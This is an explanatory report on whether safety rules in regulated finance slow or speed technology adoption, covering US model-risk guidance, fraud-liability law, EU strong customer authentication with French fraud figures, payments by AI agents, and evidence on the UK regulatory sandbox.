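# Do safety requirements in regulated finance slow or speed the adoption of new technology?

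## What is a safety requirement in finance, and how can it slow or speed a new technology?

A safety requirement in finance is a rule that makes a firm limit, test, document or pay for the harm a technology may do. The term includes supervisory guidance that firms treat as a rule. Such requirements cover card payments, online lending, trading software and the statistical models that help banks decide who gets a loan. Regulators and firms have long disagreed about how these requirements affect adoption, which here means real use of a technology by firms or customers, not its invention or a pilot. Meeting a requirement takes money and time, which can slow adoption, but the requirement may also make cautious customers willing to try the product.

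The dispute was public in 2026. In April, the three federal agencies that supervise US banks loosened their guidance on how banks should check quantitative models and excluded generative AI from it. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, defended the change in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026), arguing that guidance should not keep banks from using new tools and that supervisors had applied the old guidance well beyond its purpose. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026), published in July, reports nearly the opposite view among British firms, which widely regard the existing rules as helpful for adopting AI and prefer them to new rules written for AI. According to American Banker's *Fed's Barr*, another Federal Reserve official, Michael Barr, holds that proper regulation of fintechs (firms that offer financial services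 built on new digital technology) raises everyone's standards, and that without it banks copy their least careful competitor.

None of these statements is a measurement. Bowman was defending a policy that the Federal Reserve had just adopted. The British plan rests on conversations with industry, regulators and trade bodies, and the same firms complained that guidance was scattered and that places in supervised trials were hard to get. Still, both sides could be right about different requirements, and it helps to separate the requirements before arguing about their effect. (A version of the same dispute concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, where some people claim that safety and capability reinforce each other.)

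### Five kinds of requirement

Some requirements concern permission to operate. In the United States, a company needs a charter and deposit insurance before it can open and take insured deposits, and it can lose the insurance later if it behaves recklessly. A regulatory sandbox gives a firm limited, temporary permission to try a product on real customers under supervision.

Other safety requirements are checks before a technology is used. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the other two agencies, generally calls for a bank to validate a model before first using it. Validation means testing whether the model performs as intended and finding where it stops being reliable. The agencies want reviewers with enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing in the bank to get changes made.

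Some safety requirements limit a technology while it is in use. Under the same guidance, a bank with an urgent business need may run a model before validation is finished, but it should consider restricting what the model may do or monitoring it more closely than usual.

Liability for losses lets a firm choose its own precautions but makes it pay when they fail. US law, for example, caps a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use at $50, so the companies that handle the payment bear most of the loss from fraud.

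Finally, some safety requirements require firms to document and report what they do. US banks must tell their regulators about a serious data breach within 36 hours (Pape, *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*, 2026).

Economists often group safety requirements into broader categories. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, give a regulator three options: restrict a technology in advance, withdraw it from the market afterwards, or make its maker liable for harm. They argue that any of the three can, in principle, align a firm's interests with the public's. The options differ in how much the regulator has to know. A restriction in advance works only if somebody foresees the harm, whereas liability can be imposed after the harm has happened. They would therefore reserve advance restrictions for harms that are specific,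 foreseeable and preventable. Financial regulators seldom rely on only one of these options. A single product may need a licence, a validated model, a fraud guarantee and an incident report, which makes it hard to tell how each requirement affects adoption.

### How guidance comes to bind

Some of these requirements are law, and others are formally only advice. A US agency that wants to make a binding rule normally publishes a draft, takes comments and then issues a final text, and it can punish firms that break the rule. The 36-hour duty is a binding rule. Pape contrasts it with the regulators' promise, made in an unenforceable memo, to tell banks within 72 hours when the regulators themselves suffer a breach.

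On paper, supervisory guidance lacks the force of law. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2021), which supervises national banks, confirmed this in a formal rule, though guidance may set out what supervisors expect. In the 2026 model guidance, the agencies went further and promised that non-compliance would not bring supervisory criticism.

So it seems a bank could ignore the document. Under a footnote, however, supervisors may still act against "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, or FDIC (2026), made the same promise in its own summary but added the word "alone", so that non-compliance alone will bring no criticism.

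Congress never defined an unsafe or unsound practice. As the OCC and FDIC explain in *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), some courts have relied on a description that a regulator named John Horne gave Congress in 1966: conduct contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation that could lead to abnormal risk or loss. A bank's lawyer trying to identify those standards will naturally look at a paper in which three agencies describe sound practice. A bank that misjudges the standards can face an order to stop, daily fines and, at the extreme, the loss of its deposit insurance.

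Examiners, the officials who inspect banks, can also turn advice into obligation. Their main tool is the "matter requiring attention", a written finding that tells a bank's management to fix something. The American Action Forum, a think tank, describes such findings as informal but often mandatory in effect. Sometimes banks treat guidance as binding even without a finding. The OCC corrected misreadings of its guidance by confirming that small community banks need not validate their models every year, according to the news digest *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*. Any bank that validated its models yearly because it thought it had to was taking on an unnecessary compliance cost (the money, staff and delay that go into meeting a requirement).

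In August 2026 the OCC and FDIC narrowed examiners' discretion. Under their new definition, a practice is unsafe or unsound only if it departs from prudent standards *and* either is likely to do material harm to the bank's finances or the deposit insurance fund, or has already materially harmed the bank. Horne's definition required only "possible consequences". The agencies also set a standard for matters requiring attention, which in the proposed version was somewhat lower and required either harm that one could reasonably expect or an actual violation of banking law. The rule took effect on 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026).

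The agencies received 36 comments on the draft. One supporter complained that examiners' findings had moved decisions out of public rulemaking and into private supervision, one bank at a time. Opponents argued that the 2008 crisis had shown that written regulations failed to keep up with new products, and that sloppy procedures can be an early sign of financial trouble. The agencies replied that those critics had not demonstrated that link. By autumn, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wanted the limits scrapped because of risks that AI was adding, Law360 reported in *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but issued guidance with comparable limits on what examiners may demand, according to Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

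Researchers studying adoption who date a requirement from the day it became law may miss years when banks were already obeying it. They may also date its end from a repeal that changed little in practice.

### How a requirement slows adoption

Safety requirements affect adoption most plainly through fixed costs. Reviewing a fraud-detection model takes about the same work whether the bank has a hundred thousand customers or ten million. If the review costs $500,000, that is $5 a customer for the small bank and 5 cents for the large one. The US agencies had this in mind when they aimed the 2026 guidance mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. In *Opening Remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bowman made the point internationally that what suits a large institution with complex uses of AI does not suit a small one with simple uses. A fixed cost may therefore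 have little effect on total adoption but a considerable effect on which institutions adopt.

Delay costs a bank money even when the review itself is cheap. If a tool could save money from January but reviewers don't approve it until September, the bank loses eight months of savings. By then the vendor may have replaced the tool with a newer version that also needs review.

Regulators can prohibit a technology outright, or they can do so in effect by accepting only what they already know. Bryan and Teodoridis give an example from nuclear power. In the 1950s, engineers were studying dozens of reactor types. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission had begun to accept applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and safety rules grew up around those. Light water reactors came to dominate the world, although experts at the time did not consider them the most promising design for either efficiency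 or safety. This is one case from another industry, and subsidies also favored light water reactors. But it describes a loss that doesn't appear in adoption figures, because the technology that did spread looks like a success.

Uncertainty about what a regulator will allow can also hold a firm back, even when no rule forbids anything. Generative AI in US banks is a recent example. The April 2026 guidance excluded it as too new and fast-moving, and told banks to determine the controls through their own risk management. Bowman presented this as room to innovate, but a commentary in American Banker said it left bankers to sort out the hard questions by themselves. In June examiners began asking about AI in routine inspections, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). A bank planning a generative tool that summer still knew little about what guidance applied to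 it. In the autumn the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework of considerations, not requirements, for such systems. It suggests stricter controls where failure would do more damage, so a crude program that can move money may deserve more scrutiny than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal text.

Liability can also slow a technology if the law sets it too high. Bryan and Teodoridis reason that an innovator bears the losses from a failed experiment but collects only part of the gains from a successful one, because rivals and later inventors also benefit. An innovator that has to pay for all the harm will therefore experiment too little. But without liability, firms race to be first with products whose dangers they may know about and the regulator does not.

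### How a requirement speeds adoption

The best-known argument on this side comes from the economist George Akerlof's 1970 article *The Market for "Lemons"*, which dealt with used cars. Sellers know whether a car is sound or a "lemon", but buyers cannot tell. Suppose half the cars are sound, worth 10 to a buyer and 8 to the present owner, and half are lemons, worth 4 to a buyer and 3 to the owner. A buyer will pay at most the average, 7. No owner of a sound car will sell at that price, so the sound cars leave the market. Buyers realize this, and the price falls to 4. No sound cars are sold, even though each sale would have given the buyer and seller a combined gain of 2.

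If a regulator bans lemons, buyers know that any car on sale is sound, so they will pay up to 10 and the sound cars return to the market. The ban increases trade in the better product because it gives buyers information they could not get for themselves. But it also ends the trade in lemons, which produced a gain of 1 per car, and some people would happily buy a cheap bad car knowing what it was. A reliable label would have allowed both trades to continue, so the argument supports credible information at least as much as it supports a ban.

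Akerlof's argument carries over to finance because customers can see so little of a financial product. They cannot, for example, inspect the fraud controls behind a payment app. Banks have much the same problem when they buy models. The Federal Reserve notes that a vendor may withhold the code, data or method behind a model it sells. The UK adoption plan proposes a remedy consistent with Akerlof's argument. A qualified assessor would test an AI supplier against agreed standards, and banks would rely on the certificate for the basic checks instead of each sending out its own questionnaire.

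A requirement can also shift losses away from the user. A cardholder who knows that the bank will refund fraud does not have to judge the bank's security. Investors and business partners may similarly gain legal certainty. Firms consulted for the UK plan said they did not know who would be responsible for a payment made by an AI agent, or what would count as the customer's consent. A rule that settled these questions might cost the firms something and still bring the product to market sooner.

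Finally, safety requirements can prevent accidents that would turn the public against a technology. One spectacular failure can drive customers away from careful providers as well as the careless one, and a careful provider cannot stop this on its own. This mechanism is plausible but very hard to document, because an accident that did not happen leaves no data.

### A simple model

A little algebra shows how the same sort of rule can push adoption either way. A user adopts a technology if

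v − qL − c > 0

where v is the benefit to the user, q is the expected chance of failure, L is the user's loss if it fails, and c is the compliance cost that the provider passes on in the price. Without a rule, c is zero. Let v be 10 throughout.

The first example is a risky product with L = 200 and q = 0.08. The expected loss is 16, so the user's balance is 10 − 16 = −6 and nobody adopts it. A rule that halves the chance of failure and costs 1 raises the balance to 10 − 8 − 1 = 1, so people adopt the product because of the rule. The trust effect is the rise in adoption that occurs because users, investors or partners expect less harm.

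Now suppose a product is already fairly safe, with L = 200 and q = 0.02. Without a rule the balance is 10 − 4 = 6, and people adopt it. A rule that again halves the chance of failure but costs 9 changes the balance to 10 − 2 − 9 = −1, and adoption stops. The rule makes the product safer, but it reduces the expected loss by only 2, which is less than its cost. In general, a rule improves the user's position only when the fall in q, multiplied by L, exceeds c.

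In the third case, all the harm is third-party harm, which falls on people who neither sell nor buy the technology. L is zero for the user, so the balance is 10 without a rule and 10 − c with one. Suppose the failure rate is 0.08, as in the first case, and each failure costs bystanders 200. Counting everybody, the unregulated product does net damage of 6, but people still buy it. A rule that costs 1 and halves the failures turns that damage into a net gain of 1. But the buyer's own balance drops from 10 to 9, and a buyer whose benefit was only 0.5 gives up the product. However much good the rule does, it cannot increase demand from these buyers. This is also why sellers do not supply such safety voluntarily. Bryan and Teodoridis, presenting an argument by the economist Daron Acemoglu, note that firms will give too little weight to risks to society that do not affect their profits.

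The q in the formula is the failure rate the user believes, which may differ from the true rate, and this is how the lemons argument enters the model. If a provider's true failure rate is 0.02 but customers cannot tell the provider from its rivals and assume 0.08, they stay away. A rule that credibly guarantees 0.02 at a cost of 1 brings them in with a balance of 5, even though the provider's product is no safer than before.

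The other refinement is that liability moves the loss from the user to the provider without eliminating it. In the first case, a provider that must refund every loss has to recover 16 per user, and if it adds that to the price, the balance is −6 again. Liability helps when the provider can prevent failures more cheaply than the user can, when users overestimate the danger, or when they would rather pay a small certain sum than risk a large one.

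### How to measure the effect

A technology can spread under heavy regulation even when the regulation slows it, because falling prices or better products may drive adoption despite the rules. Suppose the share of firms using a tool rises from 20 to 30 per cent after a rule arrives, while the share among similar firms outside the rule rises from 20 to 35 per cent over the same years. The best estimate is that the rule held adoption back by 5 percentage points. Use may also fall after a rule arrives for reasons unrelated to the rule.

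That calculation is the standard method, a before-and-after comparison with an unaffected group. Its main weakness is that it assumes both groups would have followed the same trend without the rule. Regulators often target firms because they are growing unusually fast. The rule may also affect the comparison firms, if they pick up customers who leave the regulated ones.

When states or countries introduce the same rule in different years, researchers can make several comparisons, instead of just one, between places that already have the rule and places that do not yet. A national boom or slump largely cancels out in these comparisons. But governments choose when to introduce the rule, and a state that legislates early may have had a scandal or an industry that asked for the law, either of which could change technology adoption by itself.

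Size thresholds come closer to an experiment. A bank with $31 billion in assets is probably much like one with $29 billion, so a sharp difference in their use of technology at a $30 billion threshold suggests that the rule caused it. But firms know where the threshold is, and some will stay small to avoid crossing it, which spoils the comparison. The findings also apply only to firms of about that size. The threshold in the 2026 model guidance has another drawback, because the agencies say the guidance may be relevant to smaller banks with significant exposure to model risk.

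Surveys can find cases that other methods miss, such as a project that a bank dropped before anyone outside heard of it. They are also quick. For *Model risk managers see growing regulatory divergence*, Risk.net asked banks about the 2026 guidance while it was still new and found a mixed reception. Most banks expected supervisors to ease off in the United States and tighten in Europe. But surveys collect opinions from people who have an interest in the answer. A manager whose AI project is late has a reason to blame the regulator, and surveys miss start-ups that gave up before getting a licence.

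## Did protecting customers from losses help new payment technology spread?

Legal protection should speed adoption in payments if it does so anywhere, because consumers who pay electronically risk their own money on security they cannot inspect. There is fairly good reason to think that making banks pay for fraud changes what banks do, but much less evidence that it persuades customers to try a new way of paying.

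### Who pays when a thief uses the account

Two US laws limit what a customer can lose. The Truth in Lending Act sets the $50 cap on credit cards. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 covers debit cards, cash machines and other electronic transfers out of a bank account, and its limit depends on how fast the customer reports the problem. A customer who tells the bank within two business days of discovering that a card is missing loses at most $50. After that the limit rises to $500. A customer who doesn't report a theft within 60 days of receiving a statement that shows it can lose whatever the thief takes after the 60 days. In a dispute, the bank has to show that the customer authorised the payment.

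Refunding a customer for fraud shifts the loss to the bank or the shop. The bank pays the refund first, but if the thief used a credit card number online, the card network's rules usually let the bank take the money back from the shop (a "chargeback"). Customers still pay some of the cost through fees and prices.

Both laws deal with *unauthorised* payments. If a caller tricks a customer into sending the money, the customer has usually authorised the transfer, so the limits do not apply.

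Liability affects how much a bank spends on security because the bank compares the cost of a precaution with the losses it would itself avoid. Suppose fraud costs $10 million a year, and equipment costing $2 million would prevent half of it. A bank that refunds every victim saves $5 million, so it buys the equipment. If customers bear nine-tenths of the losses, the same bank saves only $500,000 and doesn't buy the equipment, even though it would still prevent $5 million of fraud.

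### Cash machines in the United States and Britain

For some years, the US and Britain treated disputed withdrawals differently, which created something like a natural experiment on this question. In 1980 a New York court believed a customer who denied making a withdrawal, over the bank's experts, who said she must have. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson writes in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* that US regulations then required banks to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove that the customer was cheating. (This slightly overstates the law, since a customer who reports late can still lose money.) British banks faced no such rule and denied that their systems were ever at fault. Their staff told people who complained of "phantom withdrawals" that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them.

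Anderson, who researched the subject in 1992, thought the British policy made the banks' security worse. Banks in English-speaking countries were dismissing about 1 per cent of their staff every year, many of them for petty theft. When an employee stole a card and its PIN, the withdrawals usually took place near the victim's home. English banks argued that a computer fault would scatter false withdrawals across the country, so they blamed local ones on careless customers and mistook theft by their own staff for evidence that the system worked. Without central records of complaints, nobody could study the pattern.

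In June 1992 a Treasury minister said that errors affected no more than two of the three million cash-machine withdrawals made each day. Under the pressure of a lawsuit, the official estimate rose to 1 in 250,000, then 1 in 100,000, then 1 in 34,000. Anderson guessed 1 in 10,000, a rate at which about one customer in four would have a problem over fifty years of weekly withdrawals. He recalled in *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail* (2015) that the lawsuit involved 2,000 people suing 13 banks for £2 million. Anderson wrote elsewhere that British banks eventually limited customers' liability for cash-machine disputes to £50.

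The US rule cost banks less by comparison, with false claims by customers costing the average bank about $15,000 a year. Anderson credits the rule with encouraging banks to develop encryption and install cameras. But many banks still lacked the tamper-resistant hardware that Visa and Mastercard expected members to use. At least 1,000 US banks processed their own transactions, and by late 1990 only 300 of these centres had bought it.

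A bank that does not have to refund customers' losses may still spend on security to protect itself from liability. Anderson argues in *Liability and Computer Security* that many security systems are at least as much about shedding liability as about reducing risk. A PIN record, for example, can help a bank win a dispute with a customer even if the PIN system is insecure.

Anderson's paper is useful evidence on incentives, but he worked as an expert for the customers suing the banks, and he gives no comparable fraud rates for the two countries. He also did not measure adoption. The evidence his paper does contain on adoption fits poorly with the trust effect, because the British were making three million withdrawals a day while their banks refused to admit mistakes.

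### Strong customer authentication, step by step

The European Union not only assigned losses but also told firms how to check a payment. Its second Payment Services Directive, known as PSD2, requires "strong customer authentication" for most electronic payments. The customer must supply at least two of three things: something only they know (such as a password), something only they have (such as a phone), and something they are (such as a fingerprint). These must be independent, so that stealing one does not give a thief another. The requirement took effect for bank transfers in September 2019 and for cards at the end of 2020.

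For an online card payment, the usual method is a protocol called 3-D Secure. Ardizzi (2017), in *Innovation in Customer Authentication Methods, Card-Based Internet Payments and User Experience*, describes the sequence. Say a customer is buying a €60 coat:

1. The customer enters the card details, and the shop's server contacts the bank that issued the card.
2. The bank opens a window or sends a prompt to its app, and the customer enters a one-time code or approves the payment there. Under PSD2 the code must work only for this amount and this seller.
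3. The bank checks the response and sends the shop a digital proof, through the shop's own payment provider.
4. The shop asks the bank to authorise the €60, attaching the proof, and the bank approves or refuses.

The bank may skip the second step for some payments, such as small ones or those its software rates as low risk, in which case the customer notices nothing.

When a shop uses 3-D Secure, the issuing bank generally takes over the shop's liability for fraudulent chargebacks. Ardizzi nevertheless reports that take-up was much slower than expected after the system appeared in the early 2000s, and that in a 2014 survey the share of successfully authenticated transactions ranged from 17 to 82 per cent across European countries. Many shops evidently thought the lost sales would cost them more than the fraud.

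### What authentication did to fraud

France publishes unusually detailed fraud figures. The table gives fraud in euros per €100,000 spent online with French cards. Beau and Lasalle (2026) presented these figures in *Présentation du 10e rapport annuel* for the national body that monitors payment security.

| Type of online card payment | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| With strong authentication | 91 | 83 |
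| Exempt, but sent through 3-D Secure | 54 | 52 |
| Exempt, and sent outside 3-D Secure | 386 | 305 |
| All online card payments | 155 | 124 |

These differences in fraud rates don't measure the effect of authentication alone. Authenticated payments had more fraud than exempt payments sent through 3-D Secure, but only because banks exempt the payments that already look safest. The very high rate outside 3-D Secure makes authentication look more effective than it is, since foreign sellers account for some of that fraud. Among purchases within France, the rate in 2025 was about €60 with strong authentication and €130 for payments with neither authentication nor 3-D Secure, according to the Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026). Limiting the comparison to France therefore reduces the ratio from nearly four to about two. Some of the remaining difference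 comes from the kind of purchase, since more than half of the unprotected spending consists of payments that the merchant starts, such as subscriptions.

Changes over time provide limited evidence that authentication reduces fraud. The fraud rate on online card payments has halved since 2020. Between 2023 and 2025, it fell from €160 to €124 per €100,000, while the rate on orders by post or telephone, which the authentication requirement does not cover, rose from €266 to €322. But these orders are a poor comparison group because thieves who fail online can try the telephone. France was also restricting telephone payments in those years, so legitimate spending by telephone shrank faster than fraud did.

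The European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (2025) jointly reported that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law does not require strong authentication. Authentication probably explains part of the gap. But French cards show a gap of about the same size in physical shops, with a fraud rate of 0.141 per cent outside the area and 0.008 per cent in France. The Observatoire attributes this second gap to older technology such as magnetic stripes.

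Fraud also moved to methods that authentication does not prevent. In "fraud by manipulation", as the French call it, the criminal typically phones the customer, pretends to be the bank and talks them into approving a payment. The Observatoire estimates the total by adding fraud on strongly authenticated card payments to fraud on online bank transfers. By that rough measure, fraud by manipulation rose 34 per cent in 2025 to €516 million, or 42 per cent of all payment fraud, about twice its share in 2021. The increase came entirely from transfers.

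Across the European Economic Area, customers bore about 85 per cent of the losses from fraudulent bank transfers in 2024. They bore 38 per cent of losses from card fraud, and that share ranged from 12 to over 87 per cent between countries, according to Huertas and Schmidt in *Reviewing EU Payments, Crypto-Assets and AI-linked fraud trends*. These shares are surprising because PSD2 normally caps a customer's loss on an unauthorised payment at €50. Huertas and Schmidt suggest that countries may interpret "authorisation" and "gross negligence" differently, and a customer can be refused a refund on either ground.

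### What it did to purchases

The compliance cost shops complained about most was lost sales from customers who gave up during authentication. Visa's *Minimising abandonment in strong customer authentication* lists some reasons customers give up: the bank has an old phone number, there is no signal, the phone is in another room, or the approval screen does not display properly.

Estimates of how often extra security checks stop customers from completing payments vary widely. PayPal told European regulators that 3-D Secure had led customers to abandon an additional 40 per cent of transactions. Ardizzi repeats this figure but warns that outsiders cannot check the method. The electronic money trade body EMA (2022) cited card-network data showing that, in the first half of 2021, about 22 per cent of card payments in web browsers and up to 53 per cent of those in apps failed to complete the extra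 check. A consultancy predicted that the requirement could cost merchants more than €100 billion in 2021 if they did not get more time to prepare (The Paypers, *SCA for PSD2 could cost merchants more than EUR 100 bln*). The firms behind these numbers had an interest in lighter rules.

A failed check doesn't always mean a lost sale, because the customer may try again with another card or may have been a thief. Even so, a small loss of sales can cost the shop more than the fraud prevented. If authentication accounts for the whole difference of €70 per €100,000 in the French domestic figures, which is a generous assumption, it prevents €70 of fraud on €100,000 of sales. A shop with a 10 per cent profit margin would lose the same amount in profit if its sales fell by €700, or 0.7 per cent. If 22 per cent of browser payments fail and one in twenty of those buyers never comes back, the shop loses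 1.1 per cent of its sales.

The best study of the question, by the Bank of Italy economist Ardizzi, predates the mandatory regime. He used half-yearly reports from about 50 payment firms, which handled 80 per cent of Italian online credit card spending between 2011 and 2016. Use of 3-D Secure authentication varied widely between firms and changed over time, so he could compare changes in authentication with changes in card spending while controlling for factors such as bank size. He found that stronger authentication may have reduced spending. However, the firms chose how quickly to adopt it, and most banks reported their use only from 2014.

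Online card transactions in Italy were growing by about 20 per cent a year during this period, so a chart of total use would not have shown such an effect.

The number of sales lost to security checks seems to depend heavily on how well banks carry them out. Stripe's *The conversion paradox* reports that French banks ask for a second factor about twice as often as banks elsewhere in the European Economic Area, but their customers still complete a high share of purchases. Stripe sells payment software and is not neutral, though its finding that strict checks need not reduce sales is at odds with the industry's usual complaints. In the first half of 2024, the number of payments that French banks passed without a challenge rose by 40 per cent. Practice and better exemptions may have removed much of the friction that merchants reported in 2021.

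### Did customers pay electronically because they felt protected?

European officials often say that protecting customers from losses helped new payment technology spread. In a reply to the EU's auditors, the European Commission (2025) credited PSD2 with ensuring users' confidence in the security of payments, notably through strong authentication. But a 2023 summary of the Commission's *Impact assessment on Commission proposal for a regulation on payment services* states that consumers "lack confidence in payments" despite the success of authentication. Neither document includes a test of whether confidence changed what people used.

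Mobile payments were already spreading quickly in French shops before their fraud rate fell sharply, so the timing does not fit the idea that greater safety won customers' trust. Their use grew sevenfold between 2021 and 2024, and their fraud rate fell by 74 per cent from 2022 to 2024. The Observatory for the Security of Payment Means' *Annual Report 2024* (2025) attributes the lower fraud rate to strong authentication when a customer adds a card to a phone. But mobile's share of card payments in shops had already doubled, from 2.8 to 5.7 per cent, between 2021 and 2022, and the big drop in fraud came in 2023. Few shoppers will have known the fraud rate in any case, and the convenience of tapping a phone may also explain the growth.

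Other French payment methods fit the theory even less well. The fraud rate on cheques fell from €78 to €69 per €100,000 in 2024, yet the value of cheques written fell by 16 per cent. The number of instant bank transfers, which are hard to recall once sent, grew by 78 per cent in 2025. An EU regulation promoting them probably contributed a lot to that growth, but weak protection against scams did not prevent it.

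Surveys of what people say they want have had mixed results. Ardizzi cites several in which perceived safety strongly affects how consumers prefer to pay, and one from which Schuh and Stavins conclude that better security would probably not change consumers' behaviour much.

The causal evidence on trust comes from mortgages rather than payments. In 2016 it emerged that staff at Wells Fargo, a large US bank, had opened accounts for customers without their permission. Yang (2025), in *Trust as an entry barrier*, treats the scandal as a sudden loss of trust in banks and compares areas with more and less exposure to it, before and after. Borrowers in the more exposed areas became more likely to take their mortgage from a fintech lender. An earlier version of the paper (Yang, 2021) also used political affiliation as a proxy for how much the scandal damaged trust. Among counties with the same exposure,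 borrowers shifted more towards fintech lenders where, by this measure, trust had fallen further. This makes it harder to attribute the result to other causes, such as Wells Fargo closing branches.

So trust can lead people to adopt a new technology. But in this case, misconduct reduced people's trust in banks relative to their new fintech competitors. No law gave fintech borrowers better protection in 2016. Mortgages are also unusual because the lender hands over the money first.

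Any trust effect from regulation should be strongest among new firms that the rule covers and customers have never heard of. A legal right to a refund holds whoever the provider is, so shoppers who rely on it should be readier to use an unknown payment app. Trust in a famous bank or card logo would not carry over in this way. Neither the French totals nor Yang's mortgage data can separate out the customers of such firms. People also trust services without any rule to protect them. The UK government notes that about 26 per cent of UK adults trust general-purpose AI tools for financial advice, and that few realise they would have no formal recourse if the advice were bad.

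### When an AI agent makes the payment

Payments by AI agents raise these questions again, even though most people have not yet used an agent to pay for anything. Suppose a customer asks an agent to book a flight to Lisbon for under £200, and it buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong week. No thief was involved, and the bank received valid credentials. The customer agreed to a purchase but not to this one, so it is unclear whether the payment was authorised and therefore who should bear the loss.

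Strong authentication also suits such payments poorly, because the code in the coat example works for only one amount and one seller, and the customer doesn't know either when instructing the agent. If customers must approve every purchase, the agent saves them much less effort. If they give it standing permission, its payments become more like those that merchants initiate. In France, fraud on merchant-initiated payments was €222 per €100,000 in 2025, compared with €83 for authenticated payments.

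The UK government's adoption plan of July 2026 reported that firms were uncertain about liability and consent, and it recommends a "trust framework" for payments made by AI agents. The framework would set out who is accountable when an agent makes a payment, how to settle disputes, and common standards for verifying an agent's identity and for the technical side of authentication. The plan does not settle who should pay for losses, and it expects the details to come from industry and a Treasury consultation. It gives no count of products delayed by the uncertainty. The French Observatoire has included the security of purchases by AI agents in its 2026–27 work programme.

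Assigning liability would probably speed adoption by firms, because a bank cannot price a risk or insure against it without knowing whether it bears that risk. The effect on customers is harder to predict, because people readily adopted British cash machines and French instant transfers with little protection. Who is liable matters as much as whether liability is assigned. A bank that had to cover every mistake by software it does not control might reasonably block agents or demand approval for each purchase. It would make more sense for the agent's developer to pay for the agent's mistakes and for the bank to pay when a thief gets past its checks, since each can prevent those losses most cheaply.

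That division works only if someone can establish which kind of loss occurred. In the phantom-withdrawal cases, the banks had the records and customers had only their word. With agents, the developer will often hold the logs of what the customer asked for, so a liability rule would also have to decide who must produce those logs and who bears the loss if they are missing.

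## Do licences and supervised trials help fintech start-ups or keep them out?

A start-up that handles other people's money usually needs a licence before it has earned anything, so it has to pay for compliance when it can least afford to. But an unknown firm has the most to gain if a licence persuades investors and customers that it is safe. In 2015 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, announced the world's first regulatory sandbox, a scheme for supervised trials, partly to help start-ups raise money. More than 50 countries have copied it, but the best evidence on whether such trials help still comes from Britain.

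### From application to exit

According to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, a three-person start-up with an app that gives automated investment advice would have to submit a testing plan. Staff decide within two or three weeks whether the plan merits a full assessment. A panel of senior officials then takes another 8 to 12 weeks to accept or reject it. An accepted firm gets a case officer and about four weeks to prepare.

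Investment advice is a regulated activity, so the firm must also apply for a licence, which the FCA restricts to the agreed test. The test usually lasts about six months. The firm reports its results within three months of finishing. If the test succeeded, the firm can ask the FCA to lift the restrictions.

Getting the licence may take longer than the test. In an earlier version of the same page, the FCA said licensing took 6 to 12 months. At that pace, the firm would finish testing roughly 15 to 22 months after it first applied.

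The British sandbox is stricter than the "deregulated space" that Fenwick, Vermeulen and Corrales Compagnucci (2018) described in *Business and Regulatory Responses to Artificial Intelligence*, where firms need not comply with existing rules. According to the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox*, the regulator may waive or modify one of its own rules for a test if the rule is overly difficult to meet, but it cannot waive national or international law. It can also promise in a letter not to discipline a firm over the test. That promise ends with the test and does not limit what the firm owes its customers, so a user who loses money through the product's mistakes keeps any legal claim. Tests normally involve few customers, which limits the damage if the product fails.

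Getting in has become harder. The figures below come from *Reference Case Number*, the FCA's reply to a freedom-of-information request. Some recent applicants may still have been waiting for a decision.

| Period | Applications | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohorts 1–5 (2016–19) | 375 | 131 | 35% |
| Cohorts 6–7 (2020–21) | 126 | 35 | 28% |
| April 2023 – March 2024 | 43 | 4 | 9% |
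| April 2024 – March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
| April 2025 – March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

According to the FCA's *Theme 4*, the most common reasons for refusal in the latest year were that the firm had not shown it needed support (59 per cent of cases) and that the product was not genuinely new (58 per cent). Some firms failed on both counts. A refused firm can still apply for a licence in the ordinary way.

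### Did the trials bring in money?

Researchers have mostly measured how much money sandbox firms raise, because investment databases record it. Funding is only indirect evidence of adoption, but start-ups rarely attract many customers without it.

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, found that firms raised 15 per cent more capital after entering the British sandbox and were 50 per cent more likely to raise any. Entry also had a significant positive effect on survival and patenting.

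The working-paper version, *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020), follows 56 firms by quarter from 2014 to mid-2019. The FCA had accepted 118 firms into its sandbox in five cohorts between November 2016 and April 2019. Of these, 106 were in PitchBook, a database of investment deals. The sample excludes large groups such as Lloyds and HSBC, and firms with missing information, which leaves the 56.

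The study used the staggered cohorts to compare firms already in the sandbox with firms that would enter later. All of these firms eventually passed the FCA's selection, so the FCA's choice of better firms cannot by itself explain the result. The study then matched 54 sandbox firms with 158 fintechs that never entered but were similar in age, industry, location, business status and the sex of the chief executive. Both comparisons showed an increase of about 15 per cent.

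The 50 per cent increase is from a low base. In an average quarter a firm had a 6.1 per cent chance of raising money, and entry added 3.1 percentage points. Even after entry, a typical firm raised nothing in about nine quarters out of ten.

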